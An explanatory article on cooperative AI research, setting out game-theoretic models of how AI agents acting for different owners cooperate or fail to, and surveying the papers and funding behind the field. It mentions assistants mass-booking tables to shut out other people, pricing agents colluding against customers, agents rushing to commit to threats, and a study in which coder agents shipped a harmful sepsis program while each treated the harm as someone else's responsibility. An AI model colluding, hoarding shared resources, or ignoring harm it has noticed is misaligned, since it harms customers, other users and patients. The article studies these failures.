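# Cooperative AI research: using game theory to study and design cooperation between artificial agents

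## What cooperative AI research studies

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial agents, and the people they act for, can reach outcomes that are better for all of them when their goals only partly agree. It draws on machine learning and on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and biologists have studied cooperation for far longer, but how it changes when software makes the choices is a newer question.

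Suppose Ada and Ben live in the same small town and both want to eat out on Saturday, but neither has decided where. Each has a software assistant whose job is to get its owner the best possible dinner. An assistant can book one table, or it can book one at every restaurant in town within minutes and cancel all but one on the night. If only Ada's assistant books everywhere, Ada keeps every option open and Ben stays at home. If both do, each gets only the tables it reaches first, and both owners choose from what is left. Both dinners are then worse than if each assistant had booked a single table, even though each did its job well. The mass-booking tactic comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field.

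In game theory, each assistant is a player, and its payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for it. Suppose each player gets 3 if both book one table and 1 if both book everything. If only one books everything, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A strategy is a rule for what a player does in each situation. Here each player makes only one decision, so its strategy is either to book one table or to book everything. Whatever Ben's assistant does, Ada's gets one point more by booking everything (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for Ben's. So both book everything. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

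Still, both players would be better off with 3 each than with 1 each. A change that makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement, and the outcomes that allow no such improvement form the Pareto frontier. The restaurant game's only equilibrium is not on that frontier. The order of its payoffs makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, the field's standard example.

Small changes to the story give different kinds of game. If Ada and Ben were a couple planning one dinner together, whatever was better for one would be better for the other, and the game would be common-interest. Their assistants could still fail to coordinate if one booked the Thai place and the other the Italian. If the town had a single free table and both wanted it, one player's gain would be the other's loss, and the game would be zero-sum. The original story is a mixed-motive game, in which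 the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

An assistant can learn to book everything without being programmed to, through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation, its policy (the usual term for a learning agent's strategy) selects an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number the developer has chosen to represent success. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make actions followed by high total reward more likely, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. More practice usually produces a better policy when a single agent learns in a stable environment, but when two agents learn together, the reward for an action also depends on the other agent's changing policy. If each assistant's reward is its own owner's payoff, both will find in trial after trial that booking everything earns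 the extra point, and they will settle at a payoff of 1 each.

### The research programme

The field takes its name and much of its vocabulary from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a paper written mostly at the AI company DeepMind. Dafoe and colleagues argued in part that machine-learning researchers had focused on the wrong games. The field's famous victories were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, which are all zero-sum. Such games suit researchers because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff however the opponent plays, but they are unusual. If two players have two choices each, and we record only how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. With three players, at least two nearly always have something to gain by working together. Yet Dafoe and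 colleagues found that about 10 to 15% of the multi-agent work cited in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers concerned games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. They sorted papers by keyword and call the measure a rough proxy.

They divided the abilities that cooperation needs into four groups and illustrated each with an example involving self-driving cars. The first is understanding, such as recognizing whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. The second is communication, such as warning the vehicles behind about debris on the road. The third is commitment. In their example, a driver waiting for a parking space blocks the lane, but would gladly let the others pass if they could credibly promise not to take the space. The fourth is institutions, the rules and norms around the drivers, such as a well-chosen congestion price. The first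 three are mostly skills that a developer can build into one agent, while an institution needs somebody who can set rules for a whole population. In the restaurant game, a rule requiring a deposit on every booking might be enough.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish cooperative AI from AI alignment, the task of making a machine's preferences match its owner's. They call alignment a "vertical" problem because one party (the principal, for whom the agent acts) has priority over the other. Cooperative AI takes the agents' preferences as given and studies the "horizontal" problem between several principals whose interests all count. Making an assistant care about strangers' dinners would solve the restaurant game, but only by changing the preferences that cooperative AI takes as given.

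*Cooperative AI*, a shorter statement for a general scientific audience, followed in *Nature* in 2021. Dafoe and five co-authors wrote that researchers need to reconceive artificial intelligence as deeply social, and pointed out that self-driving cars were still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. They wanted more work on cooperative games, on norms, and on tools that help people cooperate, according to a summary by the University of Waterloo, where one of the co-authors teaches.

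A slightly older version of the programme focuses on catastrophic failures of cooperation between very powerful systems. Clifton (2020) set it out that January in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, an agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. These failures include destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that go on destroying value for a long time. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which individual incentives lead away from an outcome that all the players prefer. Clifton expected the losses from failed bargains to grow with the power of the parties. He also expected machine intelligence to change what the parties can do, since software may be able to commit credibly to a course of action, rewrite itself or build a successor, and model other agents in ways that people cannot.

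In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) built a theoretical research agenda around those differences. Software is easy to copy, so Ada and Ben may well be running the same assistant. If Ada's copy reasons that Ben's will make the same choice as it does, the only possible outcomes are 3 points each or 1 point each, and it should book one table. The standard analysis rejects this reasoning because one copy's choice does not cause the other's, so booking everything still earns a point more. Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, as a dispute between evidential decision theory, which favours cooperation here, and causal decision theory, which does not. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that this literature gives little guidance on how to build a learning agent that follows evidential decision theory. An agent among copies may also not know which copy it is, and they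 suggest that this ignorance can help. Agents may also be able to read each other's code, a possibility game theorists long had little reason to consider.

By 2025 language-model agents were starting to act for people in earnest, and researchers shifted their focus from the abilities agents lacked to the ways their interactions could go wrong. Hammond and colleagues sorted these failures by whether the agents have the same goal and whether they should cooperate at all. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal, while conflict is the same failure between agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that ought not to happen, as when pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense.

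For the report, the researchers demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model. They trained one on the American practice of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if every driver follows it, but the pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without the training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to ease as systems get better at communicating. They do not expect the same of conflict or collusion, where the problem lies in the agents' objectives and greater ability can make the outcome worse.

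Their definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one. It covers any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is off the Pareto frontier, from a war to Ada and Ben both having a bad dinner. It is also narrower in that it excludes outcomes on the frontier, even if they are unfair. If Ada's assistant books every table in town and Ben goes hungry, the payoffs are 4 and 0, but this is not a conflict because no change could help Ben without making Ada worse off.

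The funding shows a similar shift. The 2020 paper inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to GovAI's *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary from the research centre where Dafoe worked. The first grant on the Cooperative AI Foundation's list gave $500,000 to Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, for theory. In *Research Grants 2025* the foundation put the understanding and evaluation of agents' cooperative capabilities and tendencies first. The 2026 call is larger in scale and more practical. In *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), dated 11 June, the foundation and its partners (a philanthropic organisation, an AI laboratory and a British research-funding agency) offered up to $10 million in total, in grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. The money is for:

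- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- the science of agent networks, including how collective abilities emerge and how networks fail
- stress tests of the systems for identity, reputation and commitment on which agents from different platforms rely
- methods to monitor and control whole populations of deployed agents

Applications closed on 9 August, and the foundation expected to name the recipients in the autumn. It says it made the call because most groups of agents still work for a single owner, while systems in which many owners' agents interact are only beginning to appear. The foundation also runs a summer school and funds doctoral fellowships.

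### Is it enough to align each agent with its owner?

Hammond and colleagues say that good alignment does not ensure cooperation, because agents that faithfully serve different people can still end up in conflict when those people's interests diverge. If it did, much of this programme would be unnecessary. Ada and Ben's assistants illustrate the point, though a sceptic could answer that the two owners want incompatible things.

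Conitzer and Oesterheld give a sharper example, which economists call the Traveler's Dilemma. Two agents jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality for its own part, a whole number from 0 to 7, and the overall quality, *q*, is the lower of the two numbers. People care only about *q*. The agents care about almost the same thing. Each one's payoff is *q* plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, or 2 if the numbers are equal.

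If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 lowers *q* by one but collects the whole bonus, so it gets 6 + 4 = 10. The other agent now gets only 6, and can raise its payoff to 5 + 4 = 9 by dropping to 5. Each agent keeps gaining by undercutting the other until both are at 0, with a payoff of 2 each. Neither then gains by raising its own quality, because it would lose its share of the bonus while the other part held the service at 0. This is the game's only equilibrium and the worst possible result for the people who use the service. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that typical learning algorithms which track only the learner's own payoff would end up there too.

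The slide from 7 to 0 does not require a bonus as large as 4. If the agents can adjust quality in steps of 0.01, a bonus of 0.04 produces the same slide. With even smaller steps, the agents' goals can be arbitrarily close to the human goal. Conitzer and Oesterheld also offer a second interpretation, in which each agent is perfectly aligned with its own group of people and the two groups disagree very slightly.

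Capable agents might do better by talking to each other. Ada's assistant could message Ben's and propose one table each. Both owners would gain 2 points over the equilibrium, and an assistant that really served its owner would not pass that up. Talking can help even when the alternative is war. Clifton takes an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries dispute an indivisible territory worth *d*. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* by fighting. Fighting is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust the same war simulator, they can let one run of it decide who gets the territory. Their expected payoffs are then *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each gains *c* compared with fighting.

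If *d* is 10, *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 2, war is worth 4 to the first country and the simulation is worth 6, so it should agree to simulate. But if it loses the simulation, it gets 0 by keeping its word and can still expect 4 by fighting. The loser therefore has a reason to break the agreement, even though both sides expected to gain from it. Likewise, after both assistants in the dinner example have promised to book one table, an assistant that books everything still gets 4 instead of 3.

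So the optimists must assume that agents can make promises that hold even when an agent would gain by breaking them. They must also assume that neither side gains by hiding what it knows (the simulator is useless if the two countries disagree about *p* and each has reasons to bluff), and that the parties can settle on one of the many deals that would be better than fighting. Clifton thinks broken promises and private information are the two most plausible causes of war between rational parties once simulation is possible. Software might be unusually good at removing both. But he also warns that an agent that can commit itself may rush to commit to a threat before the other side does.

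The pessimists make assumptions too. In the Traveler's Dilemma, the agents choose once, separately, with no way to make a binding deal, and each pursues even the smallest gain in its own payoff. "Aligned" must also mean loyal to one's principal. Hammond and colleagues use the word this way, but note that some writers use it for a system whose actions are good for people in general. An agent aligned in that broader sense would have no reason to seek the bonus. The example proves that alignment with owners cannot guarantee a good joint outcome. It does not show how often real agents will face such a game with no way to escape it, and the two sides differ mostly in degree on that question. The optimists seem right that able agents will find many bargains that people miss. They have less reason for confidence about the early period, when agents already act for different owners but may not yet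 have reliable ways to commit.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the easiest case, in which all agents share a goal and none has a reason to cheat. Language-model agents were asked to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The researchers chose these numbers so that no program could meet both goals. In some runs a single agent did the job, and in others a team of one manager and eight coders did it, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5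 points or less for two weaker models. But the gap did not reliably widen with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one on another task.

The coders had kept to their own modules. Often no agent tested the whole program, and agents that noticed a harmful result tended to treat it as someone else's responsibility. A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat, but it did not reliably make teams as cautious as the single agent. On this task, the remedy that worked was a written safety specification together with one coder who had the authority to change anybody's code. All the models came from one developer, and the benchmark was the single agent's own choice between lives and money, so the size of the gap should not be assumed to hold in other settings. The agents also had nothing to bargain over, so the experiment cannot settle the argument about negotiation. It does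 count against the idea that well-behaved agents with a shared goal and a way to talk will resolve such problems without help. The remedy also depended on a manager who could appoint a safety lead, and Ada and Ben's assistants have no manager in common.

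## Choosing the game

To study a situation like Ada and Ben's, a researcher first has to write it down as a game by naming the players, listing the actions open to each, and giving each player a payoff for every combination of actions. With two players and two actions each, the game fits in a small table. In the one below, Ada's assistant chooses the row, Ben's chooses the column, and Ada's payoff comes first.

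| | Ben's books one table | Ben's books everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada's books one table** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ada's books everything** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player cooperates by acting for the joint benefit at some cost or risk to itself, and defects by taking the individually safer or more profitable action. In the restaurant game, booking one table is cooperation and booking everything is defection. The game is symmetric, meaning both players face the same payoffs, so four values describe it. R (reward) is what each player gets when both cooperate, and P (punishment) is what each gets when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (sucker). In this game, T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

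### Is it a social dilemma?

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a table as a social dilemma if it meets four conditions:

- R > P, so players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so a player prefers mutual cooperation to cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim.
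- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

Greed gives a player a reason to defect on a partner who cooperates, and fear gives it a reason to defect on a partner who defects. The third condition ensures that players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns defecting. If T were 7 in the restaurant game, assistants who took turns booking everything would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. With T at 4, taking turns averages only 2. The restaurant game meets all four conditions and has both greed and fear.

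Greed and fear describe payoffs here, not feelings, so the terms can apply to software. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T − R and fear as P − S, and calls R − P the value of exchange. In the restaurant game these are 1, 1 and 2. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Greed and fear are still 1, but the value of exchange is also 1, so there is half as much to gain from cooperating. Two experiments that use a prisoner's dilemma may therefore differ considerably in how much they reward cooperation.

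The four conditions are slightly too broad, because they admit some games with no conflict between the players. For example, two programs might get 2 each if both use a new file format, 1 each if both use the old one, and nothing if they differ. If using the new format counts as cooperation, the game meets every condition, with fear as the reason to defect. But the two programs always get the same payoff as each other, which makes this a common-interest game. A researcher should also check that the players rank at least some outcomes differently.

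### Three games for two players

The order of the four payoffs determines which game a table represents. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* defines the prisoner's dilemma as T > R > P > S and the stag hunt as R > T > P > S. In chicken, the order is T > R > S > P. Leibo and colleagues treat these three as the standard social dilemmas and give them the following payoffs.

| Game | T | R | P | S | Reason to defect | Equilibria when played once |
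|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | greed and fear | both defect |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | fear | both cooperate; both defect; each cooperates half the time |
| Chicken | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | greed | one cooperates and the other defects (either way round); each cooperates half the time |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating means hunting the stag. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and crash if neither swerves. Here, cooperating means swerving.

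The three games have more in common than their stories suggest. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* builds them all from two amounts, here 3 and 1. In every game, a player gets 3 if its partner cooperates. It gets an extra 1 for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, for making the same choice as its partner in the stag hunt, and for making the opposite choice in chicken.

The equilibria depend on which action earns that extra point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains it by defecting, so defection is a dominant action, one that is best for a player whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, a player gains it by matching the other's action, so both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria. If both hunters are chasing hares, neither gains by switching to the stag alone, because their payoff would drop from 1 to 0. In chicken, a player gains the extra point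 by doing the opposite of the other, so in equilibrium one driver swerves and gets 1 while the other drives on and gets 4.

The stag hunt and chicken also have a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. If the partner cooperates with probability *q* in the stag hunt, cooperating yields 4*q* on average and defecting yields 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. These are equal when *q* is ½. When each player cooperates half the time, neither can gain by changing its own odds, so the pair is in equilibrium. In chicken, cooperating yields 1 + 2*q* and defecting yields 4*q*, so *q* is again ½. Each player's average payoff at this equilibrium is 2 in both games.

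Suppose the members of a large population meet at random and gradually switch to whatever pays better. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays more once over half the population cooperates, so cooperation spreads to everyone, and below half it dies out. In chicken, by contrast, defecting pays more when over half cooperate and cooperating pays more when under half do, so the population moves back towards half. At that point, a quarter of meetings end in a crash because both players defect.

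A researcher can use these differences to find out why an agent defects. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma could come from either greed or fear. An agent that also defects in the stag hunt but swerves in chicken probably expects its partner to defect. An agent that cooperates in the stag hunt but refuses to swerve in chicken is more likely seeking the extra point, and expects its partner to swerve.

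The stag hunt fits situations in which agents would cooperate if they were sure the others would too, such as two companies' agents switching to a security protocol that works only if both adopt it. Chicken fits contests in which one agent has to give way and the worst result is that neither does, such as two delivery robots meeting in a narrow corridor. The prisoner's dilemma fits situations in which an agent does better by defecting even when its partner is certain to cooperate.

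The choice of game also affects how useful an ability is, such as being able to visibly commit to an action before the other player moves. In the stag hunt, committing to cooperate leads both players to cooperate, since that is the partner's best reply. In chicken, the player commits to driving straight on, the other swerves, and the first player gets 4. This advantage creates the race to commit that worried Clifton. In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to cooperate achieves nothing, because the partner defects anyway. Results about commitment from one of these games can therefore be badly wrong for another.

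### Larger groups

A payoff table soon becomes unwieldy with more than two players. One example is the three-player public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues use. Each player starts with one unit and either keeps it or contributes it to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed.

If all three players contribute, the pool of 3 grows to 4.5 and each gets 1.5. If one keeps its unit, the pool of 2 grows to 3, so each contributor gets 1 and the free-rider ends up with 2, its share of the pool plus the unit it kept. If nobody contributes, each has 1. A contributed unit earns the group 1.5 but returns only 0.5 to its contributor, so keeping it is the dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute.

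Since only the number of contributors matters, a short table holds the whole game.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff for contributing** | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Payoff for keeping** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, graphs these numbers. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other players cooperate, the vertical axis shows the payoff, and each action has its own line. Here the two lines are parallel, and the line for keeping is always 0.5 higher, so a player does better by keeping its unit however many others contribute. But all players do better if everyone contributes than if everyone keeps, because each gets 1.5 (the right-hand end of the lower line) instead of 1 (the left-hand end of the upper line).

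Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the test for a social dilemma to groups of any size. Players must get a higher payoff when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and a higher payoff than they would get by cooperating among defectors. Defecting must also have a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases. The test can be drawn as a graph with one line for the payoff from cooperating and one for the payoff from defecting, plotted against the number of other players who cooperate. On the two-player version of this graph, the lines are parallel for the prisoner's dilemma and cross for the stag hunt and chicken. Defecting has the higher payoff in the stag hunt when the other player defects, and in chicken when the other player cooperates.

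The diagram also shows the game's minimum viable coalition, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines as the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everyone defected. In this game it is all three players, because two contributors would get 1 each, the same as if everyone defected. If the pool grew by a factor of 2.5, two contributors would get about 1.67 each and so would benefit even without the third. Each player would still get more by keeping their unit, so the dilemma would remain. Du and colleagues expect dilemmas with smaller minimum viable coalitions to be generally easier to solve.

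Public goods games suit situations in which each agent must contribute to something that all of them share, such as an open-source project. Hughes and colleagues distinguish them from commons dilemmas, in which each agent is tempted to take too much of a shared resource. Ada and Ben's restaurants are an example of a commons dilemma. Cooperating requires effort in a public goods game but restraint in a commons dilemma, so an agent that does nothing is free-riding in the first and cooperating in the second.

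### The trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma

A Schelling diagram works only if every player faces the same payoffs. Du and colleagues point out that real agents usually differ in their rewards, possible actions and observations. The trust game, which economists introduced in 1995, is a simple case with unequal roles. In the version by Tewolde and colleagues, player 1 has already entrusted $1 to player 2 and can now invest another $4. Player 2's business quadruples whatever it receives. Player 2 decides whether to split the proceeds equally or keep them, without knowing whether player 1 invested the $4.

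| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping the proceeds is the dominant action for player 2, which gets 20 instead of 10 if player 1 invests and 4 instead of 2 if player 1 holds back. Player 1 has no dominant action, because it does better by investing if player 2 shares (10 instead of 6) and by holding back if player 2 keeps (4 instead of 0). It therefore has to work out what player 2 will do. Since player 2 will keep the proceeds, player 1 holds back, and each gets 4 when both could have had 10.

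In the trust game, only player 2 is tempted to exploit the other. If player 2 were reliable, player 1 would invest out of self-interest, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players need a reason to cooperate. The trust game is the better model when one agent must pay, share data or hand over control before it knows whether the other will keep the deal.

The Traveler's Dilemma needs a longer chain of reasoning. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's version, two agents undercut each other's quality until the service is worthless. Tewolde and colleagues present it as a price war, in which two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other seller earns the lower price minus $2.

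No price here is dominant, but charging $4 never earns less than charging $5, and it earns more if the rival charges $4 or $5, so a rational seller can rule out $5. If both sellers have ruled out $5, $3 is better than $4 in the same way, and then $2 is better than $3. Each further step requires a seller to believe that its rival has taken the previous one. The game therefore tests how far agents reason about each other's reasoning, and it can model any race to the bottom that proceeds in small steps.

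It also shows how much depends on the list of actions. A researcher might simplify the price war to two prices. With only $2 and $3, the payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which make the game a prisoner's dilemma. With only $2 and $5, R rises to 5 and the game becomes a stag hunt. Both sellers charging $5 is then an equilibrium, because a seller that drops to $2 earns 4 instead of 5. The full game has no such equilibrium, because it includes the small price cuts that tempt sellers to start the price war.

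### When agents want different agreements

In all the games so far, it is clear which outcome counts as cooperation. Suppose Ada and Ben are again a couple planning one dinner, but Ada prefers Thai food and Ben prefers Italian. If their assistants book the same restaurant, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. If the assistants book different restaurants, both people get 0. Game theorists call this game Bach or Stravinsky, after a couple choosing a concert.

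Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by going elsewhere alone. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each assistant books its owner's favourite three times in five. The couple then meet on 12 evenings out of 25, and each gets an average payoff of 1.2, which is less than the 2 that either would get from meeting at the other's favourite.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a bargaining problem as a game that has several equilibria on the Pareto frontier and whose players disagree about which is best. In the symmetric version, the players can choose between the equilibria by flipping a coin that both can see. Each then gets 2.5 on average, and this is the recommended solution under any principle of fairness that ignores which player is which.

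When the possible agreements are unequal, principles of fairness can disagree about which to choose. Suppose the Thai restaurant gives Ada 4 and Ben 1, while the Italian one gives them 2 each. A utilitarian assistant, which maximises the total, picks the Thai place (5 against 4). An egalitarian assistant, which maximises the payoff of whoever does worst, picks the Italian one (2 against 1). An assistant following a third principle, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the two payoffs. It tosses the coin, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 multiply to 4.5, while either restaurant gives only 4. Fairness cannot always narrow the choice to one, but it can rule out some demands. For example, no impartial principle would rank payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10.

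Two assistants can both be fair-minded and want a deal, yet book different restaurants because they disagree about what is fair. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement, and they tested it with two learning methods that produce cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. One was a form of tit-for-tat, in which agents learned one policy to maximise a chosen measure of joint welfare and another to punish partners who departed from the first. Pairs of agents that had trained separately generally still cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In the unequal bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if both followed the same principle, and much worse if they followed different ones. In a version played on a grid with coins, some agents mistook their partner's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

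As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of principles it would accept. When its partner seemed to follow a different principle, the agent picked again at random from its list, and punished only real defection. In the repeated restaurant game, coordination then failed only between agents whose lists shared no principles. But an agent with a long list ends up giving in to an agent whose list has only one principle.

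The earlier problem returns when owners choose which agent to send. Suppose Ada and Ben can each send a flexible assistant or a stubborn one, and that two flexible assistants end up at each restaurant half the time. Ada gets 4 if only her assistant is stubborn, 3 if both are flexible, 2 if only Ben's is stubborn and 0 if both are. In the corresponding cases, Ben gets 2, 1.5, 1 and 0. Both sets of payoffs are ordered as in chicken. Flexible agents are better at reaching agreements, but their owners still have to settle whose agent will be flexible. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, which real owners may have reasons to hide.

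### Two common mistakes

Because the prisoner's dilemma is so familiar, researchers can easily use it to model problems of trust or bargaining, and then test the wrong remedies. In a stag hunt, a player will cooperate once it is convinced that its partner will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player convinced of the same thing still has reason to defect, and now expects a payoff of 4 from defecting instead of 1. In a bargaining problem, a player that threatens to punish defectors may end up punishing a partner that is trying to be fair. Researchers can identify the problem by supposing that a player is certain its partner will cooperate. If the player would then cooperate too, the problem is one of trust. If the two players cannot agree on what cooperating would mean, it is one of bargaining.

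A less visible mistake is to write down payoffs that leave out something the agents care about. Hughes and colleagues use a formula from behavioural economics for players who dislike inequality. With two players, it reads

*u* = own payoff − α × (amount by which one is behind) − β × (amount by which one is ahead).

With α = 0 and β = 0.5, this formula turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt for the players, though the payoff table is unchanged. A player that exploits its partner finishes 4 points ahead, so its payoff of 4 is worth only 2 to it. Mutual cooperation is still worth 3, so greed is no longer a reason to defect. Any β above 0.25 has the same effect. Raising α increases fear, because players then dislike falling behind. At α = 0.5, the payoff for cooperating with a defector drops from 0 to −2. A dislike of inequality can therefore make cooperation stable without making players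 confident enough to start cooperating.

The choice of game matters when researchers compare their predictions with what people do. *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* models players whose own motives turn the stated game into a different one. The equilibria of these altered games reflect several results of human experiments that the original equilibria do not. But a researcher who adjusts the payoffs after seeing the behaviour can explain anything, so the payoffs need support from something other than the choices they are meant to predict.

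A language model has no written reward, unlike an agent trained by reinforcement learning, whose developer specifies one, even if it may poorly reflect what the owner wants. Tewolde and colleagues note that their games are real dilemmas only if the payoffs cover everything the agent cares about, and they instructed each model to maximise its own points. Without such an instruction, a model that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma may have misread the game or may value something outside the payoff table, and we cannot tell which from its choice alone.

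## Working out when repeated play supports cooperation

Ada and Ben want dinner every Saturday, so their assistants face the same choice each week. An assistant that books everything this week can now lose out next week if the other responds by doing the same. How much that matters depends on the continuation probability, δ, the chance after each round that another follows. If δ is 0.9, a game lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average.

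### The threshold for cooperation

In a repeated game, a strategy can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. A harsh example is permanent retaliation, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting in every later round. Suppose Ben's assistant plays this way. If Ada's cooperates throughout, it gets R in every round, and its expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

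If it defects at once, it gets T in the first round and at most P in each later one:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the restaurant game, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. Defecting gains one point now but loses two points in every later round. When δ is 1/3, an average of half a round follows the current one, so the expected loss is also one point. Waiting a few weeks before defecting doesn't help Ada's assistant, because it faces the same choice every Saturday.

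*The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) derives the same condition, but its δ also covers impatience. If a player values next week's dinner half as much as this week's, a continuation probability of 0.6 has the effect of 0.3, which is too low to support cooperation. The threshold also depends on the payoffs, and it rises to 1/2 with the 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Tewolde and colleagues use.

A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Deterring a player from always defecting requires the condition above. Deterring a player from alternating between defection and cooperation, which yields T and S in turn, requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Both thresholds are 1/3 in the restaurant game. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that most of the literature uses, they are 1/2 and 2/3, so cooperation under tit-for-tat requires a longer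 expected game than under permanent retaliation.

The two strategies also differ in whether their threats are credible. Once both players are defecting for ever, neither gains by cooperating alone, so permanent retaliation is worth carrying out. Under tit-for-tat, if Ada's assistant defects once, the two assistants then take turns exploiting each other. At δ = 0.9, Ben's assistant can expect about 21 points from retaliating and 30 from continuing to cooperate, so a partner that knows this might doubt the threat.

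### Why a known last round matters

Now suppose Ada is leaving town after ten Saturdays and both assistants know it. On the tenth Saturday, there are no later games to affect, so both defect, as they would in a single game. On the ninth, both can foresee that they will defect on the tenth whatever happens, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier Saturday back to the first, and it works for 200 rounds as well as for ten. It depends on the single game having only one equilibrium. In a stag hunt, which has more than one, two players could still hunt the stag together in the last round.

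With a constant δ, players have no known last round from which to reason backward, even though the game will almost certainly end. A game that lasts ten rounds on average can therefore support cooperation when a game of exactly ten rounds cannot.

Real players often ignore this argument, which requires each to be sure that the other will reason all the way back from the last round. A player that expects its partner to cooperate for a while does better by cooperating until near the end. Fixed lengths still call for care in experiments. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used games of exactly 100 rounds to approximate endless ones, and considered this good enough because their networks were small. The approximation is riskier with a language model that can read in its prompt that it is playing the last round.

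### What the folk theorem leaves open

Repetition can support many outcomes besides cooperation. According to the folk theorem, if δ is high enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided each player's average payoff is above the lowest payoff the others could force on it as punishment. In the restaurant game that minimum is 1, because an assistant can always guarantee itself that much by booking everything.

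Tewolde and colleagues prove a version of the folk theorem in which repeated play can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the single game. The strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each remains a best reply after any history of play, including one in which somebody has defected, so the threats that sustain the outcome are credible.

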